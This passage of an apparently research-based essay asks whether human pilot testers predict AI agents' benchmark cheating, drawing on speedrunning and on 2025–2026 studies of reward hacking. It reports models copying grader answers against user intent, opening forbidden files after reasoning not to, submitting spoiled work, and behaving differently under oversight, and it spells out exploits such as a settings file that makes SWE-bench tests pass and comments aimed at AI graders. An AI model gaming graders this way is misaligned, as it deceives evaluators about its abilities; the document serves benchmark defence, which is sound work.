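Extra hours of testing also help little if ordinary players almost never do what triggers the fault. Suppose a second fault requires an odd sequence of actions, which testers and ordinary players perform once per 10 billion hours. Glitch hunters, who know which tricks to combine, trigger it once per 1,000 hours. The table compares this fault with the first, which glitch hunters trigger no more often than anyone else.

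| Fault | 200,000 hours of testing | 20 million hours of ordinary play | 5,000 hours of glitch hunting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can trigger it by chance | 18% | almost 100% | 0.5% |
| It requires an odd sequence | 0.002% | 0.2% | 99% |

The companion deaths are clearly the first kind of fault. The Deku Tree warp looks more like the second, because it requires a bottle, a jump and precise timing at a door. The zip is harder to classify because players block and walk all the time, and a few of the millions who play could easily have hit the right frame by accident.

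Testers can miss exploits even when they are trying to finish a game quickly. One former tester told TechSpot that he and his colleagues spent many nights speedrunning BioShock Infinite while testing it. Years later, he watched a record run in which the player used a bug to get outside a level, and he was furious that he hadn't caught it. He knew the game well, but he didn't have the hours or the shared discoveries of a whole community.

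### Had the testers already found it?

Developers sometimes already know about the exploits that speedrunners use. In TheGamer's *The Outer Worlds Devs Impressed By 12 Minute Speedrun*, two of the game's lead developers watch a player finish it in about 12 minutes and admit they used many of the same exploits while testing. This supports the idea that studios knowingly release games with skips in them. However, developers commenting for an audience may not want to look surprised, and these two may have missed some of the exploits, since they only claimed to have used "many" of them.

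According to 80 Level's *Remedy Won't Fix a Bug in Alan Wake 2 Used by Speedrunners*, the game's developers learned from a speedrun in 2025 that players could press a lift's buttons from outside the lift in one of its expansions. They decided to leave the bug in. If Remedy had said only that it wouldn't fix the bug, people might have assumed that its testers already knew about it.

It is less clear whether testers missed the swingboost, a glitch that players of Ratchet & Clank: Rift Apart soon discovered and that gave them enough speed to skip large parts of the game. Grant Parker, one of the game's designers, told Kotaku Australia that the studio's testers found exploits before release and that the team chose which to fix. He didn't say whether they had found the swingboost.

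Nintendo does not appear to have said whether its testers ever found the wrong warp. A version of the trick still worked in the 2011 remake of Ocarina of Time, but that doesn't show whether Nintendo knew about it. Players discovered the trick only the following year, so Nintendo may not have known about it either. Or the team may have known and left it in, since a programmer explains in Nintendo's *The Idealized Borderline* that the team deliberately kept as many of the old bugs as it could because players enjoyed them.

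In *Speedruns as assemblage*, May and McKissack (2022) analysed videos of developers watching speedruns of their own games. The developers tended to compare the length of the run with the years of work behind the game, explain tricks as products of the game's systems, and discuss how to regain control of the game. These videos may contain more admissions like those about The Outer Worlds, but May and McKissack didn't count how many skips the testers had already found.

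A studio could check whether its testers found each famous skip by searching its old bug reports. A contractor who tested for Nintendo told TechSpot that the company records every bug and asks for video of each, so Nintendo may well have this evidence. Without such records, we can't tell how much of the difference between testers and speedrunners comes from goals, hours of play, shared knowledge or decisions not to fix bugs, though the known cases suggest that it varies from one skip to another.

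### How far the comparison with task piloting goes

Speedruns and benchmark tasks are alike in three ways. Both have a definite goal, such as reaching the closing credits or scoring 1. In both, a program enforces the rules as coded, even where they differ from what the designer intended. And both eventually attract someone who tries much harder than the testers did to reach the goal by any available route.

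Using the wrong warp in an Any% run is not a task exploit, because the purpose of the run is to reach the ending by any route. Faking a run is closer to an exploit, because the runner gets credit for a time they didn't achieve. One early Ocarina of Time record-holder, known as TSA, joined footage from separate attempts to make his times look faster. Moderators now check videos for this.

A skip in a game doesn't spoil anyone's measurement, so a studio can leave it in. The studio mostly has to consider whether ordinary players will trigger it by mistake. Some Rift Apart players were dying after setting off the swingboost accidentally, so the studio made it harder to perform but left it possible for speedrunners. A Hat in Time's developers similarly promised not to remove an exploit after release if speedrunners valued it and it was unlikely to harm ordinary players' experience.

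Making an exploit harder to find would be the wrong repair for a benchmark. If the designer of the sales task moved the March totals to a more obscure folder, an agent that searched the whole container could still find them, but cooperative testers would be even less likely to, so the designer would lose her best chance of hearing about the loophole.

Game studios also show that hearing about a fault isn't enough to get it fixed. The formula for revealing an exploit covers only what happens until the designer learns of it, and she must then decide that it matters. If she judges a report by how likely an ordinary programmer is to open the build folder, she may mark it "won't fix", as a studio might.

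Game testers are told to look for faults and still miss ways to break a game. Most pilot testers aren't told to look, which is a reason to expect them to miss more. But a game is much larger than most benchmark tasks. A tester told to break the sales task could probably list every file in its container within an hour, while nobody could try every sequence of jumps in Ocarina of Time.

Speedrunners can spend years on a game, and they publish what they find because other players admire it. An agent has no such reason to tell the designer how it got its score. It may not need years to find an exploit, because evaluators can run it thousands of times.

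Some game developers have brought in speedrunners before release. The makers of A Hat in Time gave an early version to Narcissa Wright in 2013, and Scully-Blaker points out that this gave the studio an experienced tester who would play in ways other people naturally wouldn't. TUNIC's designer, Andrew Shouldice, also worked with people from the speedrunning community, and told DBLTAP that they helped him decide which bugs to keep. A benchmark designer could also bring in speedrunners, but would have to remove the exploits they found, including those no ordinary tester would use.

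## Whether AI models behave like the people who tested the task

A designer who concludes that AI agents won't exploit her task because her human testers didn't is assuming that the agents will notice exploits, choose to use them and succeed in using them about as often as the testers do. The agents don't need to resemble people in general for her conclusion to hold.

Small differences at each step multiply. With the invented numbers used earlier, fewer than one tester in a hundred will copy the March totals. An agent will copy them in 24% of its runs if it notices the file 60% of the time, then decides to copy them half the time and succeeds in four attempts out of five.

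### What o3 knew about its own cheating

In 2025, METR could compare people and a model on the same tasks. Its human baseliners almost never cheated in the ways models do. An early version of o3 cheated in only 0.7% of HCAST runs, so people were a reasonable guide to its behaviour there. On RE-Bench, it cheated in about 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often, so people were a very poor guide. METR suggests that the visible scoring function, harder tasks or different software connecting the model to its tools might explain the increase.

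o3 often knew what the user wanted. After it had planned to copy the grader's answer in the graphics-processor task, METR asked ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. (On some other tasks, it reliably thought its cheating was acceptable.) METR also tried adding instructions to one task, with 20 runs for each version. Asking o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs.

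Most people who work out what a task's designer wants then do it, which is why cooperative testers leave exploits alone. The AI model o3 could work out the designer's intent equally well, but understanding it did not make o3 comply. People differ from o3 only in degree, since up to 42% of participants in the traffic-light experiments broke a rule they had just read.

Later models can show the same gap. Phan and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess the model's ability. After a checker rejected seven designs, the model reasoned that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission because this would misrepresent what it could do, but its next command opened the colleague's file.

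Other models may not realise that they are cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked models about their behaviour after they had tried to cheat. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models called the cheating wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules. A model that has misunderstood the rules is like the programmer who sincerely thinks he may use the build folder, and a clearer instruction might stop it.

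### Three studies from 2026

AISI studied cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters called a flag. Each task has rules about which systems the model may attack. An AI monitor checked the record of each run for actions that broke those rules, such as attacking the machine the model was running on or searching the internet for a solution.

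All five models tested by AISI tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts in 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview, the lowest rate, and 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, the highest. The true rates may be higher, because the monitor can miss cases. But these are attempts, and AISI also reviews transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating out of its published scores.

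*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found much more cheating. The researchers, from the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark built from past hacking competitions. Each model attempted every puzzle once under each of three sets of instructions. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once, and 78 of the 210 successful runs (37.1%) involved cheating. GPT-5.4 cheated on eight of the ten puzzles it solved.

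Those instructions did not rule out looking up the answer, however, and the agents had web search. Of the 167 runs with cheating, 161 involved searching for published solutions or flags. These searches are task exploits, because a score that comes from somebody else's solution is a poor measure of hacking ability. But they are weaker evidence of disobedience than o3's behaviour, since a person who looks up a puzzle's solution may not consider it cheating if nobody has forbidden it.

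Earlier audits of Cybench found cheating in only 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their wider definition of cheating, which includes failed attempts and searches through the agent's own container, and partly to other evaluators' instructions, which may have discouraged cheating.

In the third study, CheatBench, the nine agents' overall cheating rates ranged from 11% to 78%. In one task, the agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, but data stored in the image file points to another file with the coordinates. Phan and colleagues count opening that file as cheating.

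Cheating rates differed widely between kinds of task. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the lowest overall rate, cheated in 62% of its mathematics runs and in none of its creative writing, drawing, office work, board game or software engineering runs. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of board games and 100% of office tasks. A designer who knows a model's average rate therefore can't assume that it applies to her task.

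### Why one model has several cheating rates

Three of these tests included GPT-5.4, and its rate varied from 9% to 62%.

| Test | Instructions about cheating | Runs in which GPT-5.4 cheated |
|---|---|---|
| BAITBENCH | None | 62% |
| BAITBENCH | Warning against several kinds of invalid shortcut | 38% |
| Cybench | None | 57% |
| Cybench | Solve it legitimately and don't look up the answer | 30% |
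| Cybench | Forbidden actions listed, with automatic failure for any of them | 9% |
| AISI's cybersecurity tests | Each task's own rules | 14% |

Instructions explain part of this variation, and the number of opportunities to cheat in each test explains another part. Suppose a model uses an exploit half the time when it could find one. If one task in fifty has such an exploit, the model will cheat in 1% of its runs, and if every task has one, it will cheat in 50%. METR's 0.7% figure for o3 was an average over all HCAST tasks, many of which probably had no exploit that o3 could find, whereas most CheatBench tasks contain a planted clue.

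What an agent gains from an exploit also matters. The shortcuts in *BAITBENCH* can produce a better score than honest work can, which makes them attractive even to an agent that can do the work. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), honest work could earn full credit, so an exploit mainly saved effort. The 13 models tested had exploit rates ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

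One of Thaman's examples is very close to the sales task. o3 had to search a large log for certain identifiers, and doing this honestly would have taken about eight steps. Instead, it took two steps to list the task folder, find a file of answers meant for the grader, and copy them. An agent may list a folder routinely, so it can come across a file that a programmer would never see.

Agents also cheat more when honest work fails. In CheatBench's jigsaw task, the agent must count the pieces by eye, but the checker accepts only a planted, incorrect number. The protein checker likewise accepts only sequences that the designers planted. An honest agent therefore keeps failing without knowing why, much like the programmer who has spent five hours on the repair. This makes CheatBench a good test of what agents do under pressure, but its cheating rates are probably higher than they would be on tasks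 the agent can solve. Thaman similarly found that models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

Clean human trials may therefore predict an agent's behaviour best on tasks that are easy for the agent, but benchmark designers mostly want tasks that are hard for current models.

The software around a model can change its behaviour. When Phan and colleagues moved Muse Spark 1.3 from its developer's software to a general-purpose alternative, its average rate rose from 42% to 97%. Models' rankings can also change between tests. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had recorded for any public model, according to The Decoder, but in AISI's tests it cheated slightly less often than GPT-5.4.

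### Telling agents not to cheat

Instructions had little effect on o3, but they work much better on some recent models. Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to their prompts and retested four agents. They also tried a milder reminder asking the agents to solve the problem themselves and submit their own work.

| Agent | Original prompt | "Do your own work" reminder | "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|
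| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |

On Cybench, the strictest instructions reduced the share of runs with attempted cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. The share with honest solutions rose from 26.1% to 34.4%, perhaps because agents that would have looked up the answer had to try the puzzle instead. Claude Opus 4.8's cheating attempts fell from 65% of the puzzles to none, and its honest solutions rose from 8 to 14. Kouremetis and colleagues warn that two runs of the same model can differ by about four puzzles by chance, but a change this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

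Even under the strict instructions, eight models had at least one success that involved cheating. Web searches for solutions fell sharply, but the number of runs in which agents searched their own containers for the flag or the grader's files rose from 15 to 20. In seven runs, the agent referred to the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

On BAITBENCH, a warning against invalid shortcuts lowered the average cheating rate only from 60% to 54%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated slightly more often with the warning. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it didn't help either. BAITBENCH used older models than CheatBench, which may explain some of the difference, although GPT-5.4 responded fairly well to instructions in both BAITBENCH and Cybench.

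Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* that developers have made models "extremely rabid instruction followers", sometimes to a fault. This suggests that some agents need the designer to tell them not to copy the totals in the sales task, whereas a programmer testing it cooperatively infers this from the task's purpose.

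A task designer can't forbid copying a file that she doesn't know about, and if she did know about it, she could just delete it. A general instruction not to cheat is easy to add and doesn't require her to know about the file. It makes an agent's score more trustworthy, but it also makes the agent less likely to reveal the file, so the loophole may remain for a less obedient agent to find.

Sometimes the wording of a task encourages cheating. Phan and colleagues repeated a chess test in which they told the agent that the evaluators wanted to measure its ability to beat the best chess programs. GPT-6 Astra secretly consulted a chess engine in 90% of its games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. When they changed one sentence of the prompt to refer to "chess ability with other players" instead, the rates fell to 15% and 0%. Each figure is based on 20 games. No agent can beat the best chess programs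 by its own play, so the original prompt did not make clear what the evaluators wanted. Cooperative testers are good at catching this kind of fault, and catching it here would have prevented most of the cheating.

### The case for trusting a cooperative human

The newest models from some developers cheat so rarely that a cooperative person may soon be a fair stand-in for them. On Gray Swan's benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra had a cheating rate of 0.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 had a rate of 4.1%. Both are far below the share of people who broke the traffic-light rule, although the tasks are too different to compare directly. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to circumvent controls or take other harmful actions in realistic computer work.

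There are reasons to expect this to continue. Developers want to reduce cheating because their customers dislike it. AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and concluded that training details have a large influence. Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models supports this conclusion. The models share an architecture and initial training, but the one then trained mainly on human-style examples cheated in 0.6% of runs, compared with 13.9% for the one trained by reinforcement learning. Developers can therefore presumably train models that seldom cheat.

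This argument is already fairly convincing in some cases. If the designer wants to test only GPT-6.2 Astra on a repair it can easily do, with a clear instruction not to cheat, she can reasonably expect it to behave like her programmers. The argument is weaker for a public benchmark, which any model can take.

On the same Gray Swan test, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The designer's testers can't behave like both these models and GPT-6.2 Astra. If an honest model scores 60% on her benchmark and a model that is worse at programming scores 75% by using exploits, she will rank the worse model higher.

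### Rare exploits and repeated runs

Low rates also matter more when evaluators run a model many times. At 0.8% per run, an evaluator should expect about four cases in 500 runs and has a 98% chance of seeing at least one. Four cases would hardly change an average score, but they could matter a lot if they fell on the few hardest tasks, where one success can make a model look much more capable than it is.

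An average can also hide frequent cheating in a single scenario. Gray Swan's test has 25 scenarios. If they count equally, an average of 0.8% could come from a model that cheats in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the others. Such concentrations occur, as o3's behaviour on one RE-Bench task showed.

Testing the agent a few times can miss a rare exploit. In *Why do models task game*, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to speed up a chart display without changing how it looked. The automatic checks for speed and appearance were switched off. In 2 of 77 runs, the model met the time limit by spoiling the chart, recognised that the remaining checks wouldn't catch this, and submitted the work anyway. At that rate, thirty runs would have about a 45% chance of showing no exploit.

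The same researchers found that the model's behaviour depended on what it believed about oversight and the grader's abilities. People respond to oversight too, at least when they are likely to be caught. An agent that behaves well in a closely watched test may therefore behave differently elsewhere. But the evidence is mixed. In CheatBench, agents that said they suspected someone was testing their honesty cheated in 75% of runs, compared with 62% for the others.

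### When agents have practised on the task

A baseliner usually sees a task for the first time, but a developer may have trained an agent on it, or on many tasks like it. If copying a leftover file earned a reward during training, the agent will have learned to look for such files. The designer's human trials can't reflect this, particularly if the training happened after she published the task.

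Learning to exploit some tasks can make a model more likely to exploit others. In *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on examples of reward hacking that did only minor harm. Its rate of reward hacking on more harmful tasks, which it hadn't seen in training, rose from 28% to 78%. The researchers chose the examples to teach reward hacking, so ordinary training may have a much weaker effect.

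Training on flawed benchmarks could accidentally teach a model the same lesson. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* points to SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests check for features that the issue doesn't mention. Honest attempts at tasks like these would often fail, so a model trained on them could learn to satisfy the grader instead of the user. A cooperative tester can help by reporting unfair tasks before anyone trains a model on them.

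Developers can also train against cheating, but METR warns that penalising only the cheating they detect may teach a model to cheat in ways they don't detect. A falling rate of detected cheating could then mean either that the model is more honest or that its exploits are harder to recognise. Phan and colleagues similarly note that a low score on their benchmark shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that they had planned.

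The 2026 studies compare models with one another, not with people, so they can't show directly how closely any model resembles a human tester. A designer could find out by planting a harmless answer file in a practice task, giving that task to her testers and to each agent, and recording which of them open the file and which use it. If both groups left it alone, she would have some reason to treat her testers as stand-ins for those agents on similar tasks. She would have to repeat the comparison for each new model.

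## What adversarial probing finds that cooperative testing does not

Suppose the designer of the sales task hires another programmer and tells him to get a score of 1 without repairing the program. She pays him for each exploit he demonstrates, and she gives him the checking script and the files she used to build the container. This is adversarial probing, which differs from cooperative testing in the tester's instructions, what counts as success and how much of the task the tester can see.

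The instruction mainly raises u, the chance that a tester uses an exploit he has noticed. The designer now wants him to copy the March totals, so the tester has no reason to decline. The instruction should also raise n, the chance of noticing, because it gives him a reason to look around the container. Paying for exploits raises t, since he earns nothing by keeping quiet. It also raises r, because the reviewer expects an exploit and has the tester's explanation of it. Access to the script raises n further, and it raises e, the chance that an attempt succeeds, because the tester can see exactly what the grader checks.

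Suppose that u is 1 and that e, r and t are all 0.9. An adversarial tester's chance of revealing an exploit is then 0.98 × n. If he notices no more than the cooperative testers did (n = 0.2), his chance is about 20%, compared with 0.4% for a cooperative tester and 12% for one whom the designer questions afterwards. If n rises to 0.6, his chance is about 59%. An adversarial tester is therefore far more likely to reveal an exploit than an ordinary pilot tester, but most of his advantage over a well-questioned one has to come from noticing more.

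### Mindset or experience?

Telling someone to attack a task may not make them notice much more. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) attributes the difficulty of foreseeing exploits partly to mindset. Anticipating how an agent could reward hack is "not the headspace most domain experts live in", so experts are good at finding problems with a task but can rarely certify that it is correct. If mindset is the only obstacle, an instruction to attack might be enough to overcome it.

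The closest evidence about people comes from software security. *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery* (Votipka, 2020) includes a 2018 study based on interviews with 10 software testers and 15 white-hat hackers. White-hat hackers look for security flaws in released software and report them to the companies, often for a reward. The two groups described much the same process. They learned how a program worked, identified the parts an attacker could influence, tried unusual inputs, and repeated these steps until they recognised a flaw. They also reported similar knowledge of operating systems, networks and programming languages.

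The groups differed most in the range of flaws they had seen. All 15 hackers mentioned reading reports of flaws in a variety of programs, but only one tester did. Thirteen hackers and four testers had taken part in hacking exercises. One hacker searched a complex program for a summer without success. After reading bug reports for similar programs, the hacker went back to the first one and found a flaw in about a month. A tester who stumbled on a flaw in how her program handled LinkedIn logins made sure afterwards to test the Facebook and Twitter logins too. Having seen a pattern before seems to help a great deal, as it did for the chess Grand Masters.

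All 25 people were describing how they look for security flaws, so both groups already had a reason to attack. This counts against the idea that an instruction is enough. But the study relied on participants' accounts of their own work and didn't have the two groups search the same program. The testers who volunteered may also have been unusually interested in security, since the recruiters had told them what the study was about. The groups differed in other ways too. For example, testers could talk to the developers, which one tester saw as both a help and a hindrance because it is hard to ignore what you already know about a program.

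The most plausible reading is that people look for flaws when they are told to, and that experience helps them recognise what they see. Experienced people can also pass on what they know. One tester told the interviewers that two colleagues with a background in security had started pointing out flaws to the rest of the team, and that within three years outside reviewers were finding far fewer vulnerabilities in the company's product.

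### Asking AI agents to cheat

The best evidence of what adversarial probing finds comes from AI agents. In his earlier guide for task writers, Bercovich recommends a "please hack" run, in which the designer asks agents to beat the grader and studies their attempts before releasing the task. He set up an automatic version for every task submitted to Terminal-Bench.

*Terminal Wrench* grew out of a benchmark review in which agents could get past more than 15% of the graders. It took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks and added a passage to each prompt telling the agent to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended. More than 40,000 attempts turned up 395 suspicious tasks, and a second round with more attempts at each confirmed exploits in 331 of them, about 18% of the original 1,860. The rate for individual benchmarks ranged from 13% to 24%.

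Of the 3,632 successful exploits in the final collection, 62% involved a hollow implementation, a program that passes the tests but contains no real logic. Cooperative testers never submit such programs. Rarer exploits included reading the answer key and replacing the system's own tools with altered versions.

So an instruction was enough for these agents. But their training had probably included far more bug reports than any of the interviewed hackers had read, so the instruction may have worked only because the agents already had that experience. None of the audits gave the same instruction to ordinary programmers.

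Models instructed to attack a task also sometimes solve it honestly. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 1,027 of its 2,462 attempts (42%), compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures don't show whether Opus declined to cheat or found the honest solution first. A designer who uses a single model as her attacker could mistake its honest solutions for evidence that the task is secure.

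The same project also measured how well a model recognizes exploits, and such figures are rare. GPT-5.4 read records of exploits and of honest solutions and rated how suspicious each one looked. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the honest solutions, it caught 82% of the exploits when the records included the attackers' comments, which often mentioned hacking, and 44% when the records contained only commands and their results. A log of a human tester's commands is more like the second kind of record, so a reviewer can recognize an exploit more easily when an attacker has explained it.

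### How BenchJack audits a benchmark

BenchJack, the auditing system in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, gives an AI coding agent a method as well as an instruction. It works in three stages:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The agent installs the benchmark, finds the code that does the scoring, and maps every point where the grader handles something that a test-taker could have changed.
2. **Flaw scan.** It checks the benchmark for eight classes of flaw, with help from programs that search code for risky patterns, and records where each flaw is and how serious it looks.
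3. **Exploit construction.** It writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official scoring process. The exploit can use only information and actions that would be available to a model during a normal evaluation.

The last stage settles many arguments about whether a flaw matters, because it shows whether the exploit scores. BenchJack's eight classes come from earlier cases of reward hacking. The examples in the table apply them to the sales task.

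| Class of flaw | Possible example in the sales task |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment | The agent can edit the checking script |
| The answers come with the test | The March totals are in the build folder |
| The grader runs code that the agent controls | The submitted program changes the list of correct totals when the script runs it |
| Text in the submission can sway an AI grader | A comment in the program tells the AI grader to award a 1 |
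| The grader matches text too loosely | The script accepts any output that contains the right totals, even among thousands of wrong ones |
| The checks miss part of the task | The script tests only March |
| The grader trusts a result that the agent can alter | The script reads the result from a log that the program writes |
| The agent has more permissions than it needs | The agent can replace the software that runs the script |

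BenchJack found 219 flaws in the ten benchmarks it tested. It got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks vary too much for one exploit to cover them all. Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and those that affected every task caused nearly all the damage.

SWE-bench Verified was one of the nine. Its grader restores a project's test files to their original state before running them, so an agent gains nothing by editing them. However, the grader doesn't remove files that the agent has added. The test runner automatically loads a settings file with a particular name, and that file can change how the runner reports results. An agent can therefore add a settings file that makes every test appear to pass, and the grader accepts the report.

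The individual tests are sound, so the developers who reviewed the benchmark for OpenAI in 2024 could have read them all carefully without noticing the exploit. A programmer who fixed the bugs honestly would also have had no reason to create the file. To find the exploit, someone has to ask what happens to a file that isn't supposed to be there, and few people other than attackers would think to ask that.

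### Repairing the flaws

Another coding agent then repaired each benchmark, and almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack searched the repaired benchmarks for new exploits, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of them. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable, because small changes to the code can't fix a design that lets the agent interfere with its own grading.

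Repeated rounds worked much better on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, the four benchmarks with sounder designs. After three rounds, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of their tasks, and none on WebArena or OSWorld.

That is a large improvement, but zero means only that BenchJack found nothing more. The attacker and the repairer both ran on Claude Code, so they may have missed the same flaws. If so, a different attacker would be a better check than a fourth round with the same one.

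A fix can also make the task impossible, so Bercovich advises running the normal solution again after each one. If the designer deletes the whole build folder to remove the leftover totals, she may also delete a file that the sales program needs. A cooperative tester would notice this problem at once, but an attacker might never find it.

### Finding exploits with a checklist

People can also find exploits without acting as attackers if they have the right questions to ask. Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for this purpose. People use it to check whether only an agent with the intended ability can do a task (task validity) and whether a passing result means that the agent did the task (outcome validity).

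One question on the checklist is whether an agent could pass by listing every possible answer, and another is whether it can access the correct answers. The checklist also recommends investigating odd results from pilot runs. For example, agents that succeed only on the difficult tasks may have found a shortcut.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. Besides the τ-bench flaw that rewarded an agent for doing nothing, they found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, another programming benchmark, without completing any tasks. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated agents' success at writing correct code by 31 percentage points because its test inputs varied too little. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, during its development reduced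 overestimation by 33 percentage points.

BenchJack describes this work as manual inspection and argues that people can't inspect every new benchmark by hand, which is probably true. But the results are encouraging for a designer with one benchmark to check, because a checklist of past exploits gives ordinary reviewers some of the experience that hackers get from reading bug reports.

### Instructed attacks in OWE-Bench

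Instructed attacks were one of several checks that Cole and colleagues ran before accepting a task into OWE-Bench. Three human reviewers also had to approve each task. Roughly 400 candidates passed the automatic checks, and 26 were accepted.

In the evaluation that followed, 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%) contained an attempted exploit. No agent raised its score by tampering with the grader. One model tried and failed to recover the hidden test cases by guessing the numbers used to generate them. The eight attempts that earned any credit exploited the tasks themselves, for instance by submitting stored copies of public examples.

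Cole and colleagues don't report how many exploits the instructed attacks found, so it's hard to say how much of this success came from them. The grader's design must have helped a great deal. It runs separately from the agent's workspace, accepts only the files the task requires, and uses its own clean copy of the checking code, so the trick with the added settings file would not work. Choosing 26 tasks out of 400 would also have removed many weak ones.

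### What attackers miss

An attacker with a list of known flaws may overlook a new kind. BenchJack's makers checked that their eight classes of flaw covered every case they had reviewed, but they had derived the classes from those same cases. Instructions can also narrow a search. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that the wording of the instructions changed how often AI attackers got harmful output from language models.

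Two of the audits, both covering a set of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, show how much an attack can miss. Terminal Wrench's agents found exploits in 14 of the tasks (16%), while BenchJack's exploit worked on nearly all of them. The results differ mainly because Terminal Wrench collected exploits specific to individual tasks, whereas BenchJack used a weakness in how the whole benchmark separates agents from the grader. Someone who had seen only Terminal Wrench's results might have concluded that the other 75 tasks were safe.

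A failed attack is still much better evidence than a clean pilot run. If an attacker has a 59% chance of revealing an exploit when a task contains one, a single failed attack lowers the probability that the task is exploitable from 15% to about 7%. But attackers can share blind spots too. If they all overlook added settings files, a tenth failed attack provides little evidence beyond the first.

Attackers may also find exploits that no ordinary run would use. Uninstructed models cheat much less often than instructed ones, so BenchJack's near-perfect score on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean that published scores on it are mostly fake. Bercovich thinks a designer should still worry about an agent that replaces the system's own tools, even if the models she tests don't cheat, because people shouldn't trust a benchmark that can be gamed. That seems right for a public benchmark, where she can't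 choose who takes the test. For a private test of one well-behaved model, she might remove the leftover answers and not defend against more unusual attacks.

Sources disagree somewhat about which repairs are worth making. BenchJack lists excessive permissions as a flaw, while Bercovich prefers to give agents unrestricted access because working around permissions makes a task harder in an uninteresting way. Running the grader outside the agent's container makes these views easier to reconcile, since the agent can then fully control its container without being able to change its score.

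Finally, attackers can't replace cooperative testers, because they reveal very little about whether a task is clear or how long it takes.

### Comparing attackers and cooperative testers directly

None of these audits had cooperative and adversarial people attempt the same tasks. Terminal Wrench doesn't provide this comparison for AI agents either. It includes 2,352 attempts made without the instruction to attack, but *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes these as successful attempts in which the agent solved the task legitimately. A set of attempts that excludes cheating can't show how often agents cheat when they aren't told to attack.

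A fairly simple trial with people could test whether the instruction to attack or security experience matters more. It would recruit ordinary programmers and security specialists, then randomly assign half of each group to complete the tasks normally and the other half to try to score without doing the work. If the instruction matters most, the attackers in both groups should find many more exploits than the cooperative testers. If experience matters most, the specialists should find far more than the programmers, especially among the attackers. Another group of programmers could receive the attack instruction and a page of past exploits, to show how much of the specialists' advantage a short lesson can provide.

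The researchers should plant exploits in the tasks so that they know what there is to find. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* does this with a script that puts a task's reference solution and tests into a folder the agent can open. The script also adds monitoring software that logs every attempt to read or change these files. It works on any task in the same format, so the researchers could prepare dozens with little effort.

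They would need to plant more than one kind of exploit, however. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* compared four models across benchmarks. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often, but it cheated least on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and an agent can pass only by cheating. People may vary in the same way, so a tester who would never edit a grader might still read a leftover file. Some tasks should have no planted exploit, to show how often testers report one that isn't there. A few naturally occurring exploits would also help, since planted ones may be unusually easy to spot.

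The researchers could then estimate each term of the formula separately:

| Term | What to record |
|---|---|
| n, noticing | Whether the tester opened the relevant file, and whether he says afterwards that he saw how to use it |
| u, willingness | Whether a tester who noticed the exploit tried to use it |
| e, execution | Whether the attempt scored |
| r, recognition | Whether a reviewer who doesn't know the tester's instructions can identify the exploit from the record |
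| t, telling | Whether the tester reported the exploit, first unprompted and then when asked |

These must be measured separately because one action can mean several things. In one run of *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Claude Opus 5 read a test file that contained the full solution, matched its own program to it, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the work without the file. The monitoring software counts that run as a hack, but the agent also told the designer about a loophole without being asked.

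The time of each action is also worth recording. Among agents warned that the environment might be vulnerable, half of those that opened the planted files had done so by the end of the first quarter of the run. They probably came across the files while exploring. A programmer who opens the files after five hours of failure is more likely to be looking for a way around the task.

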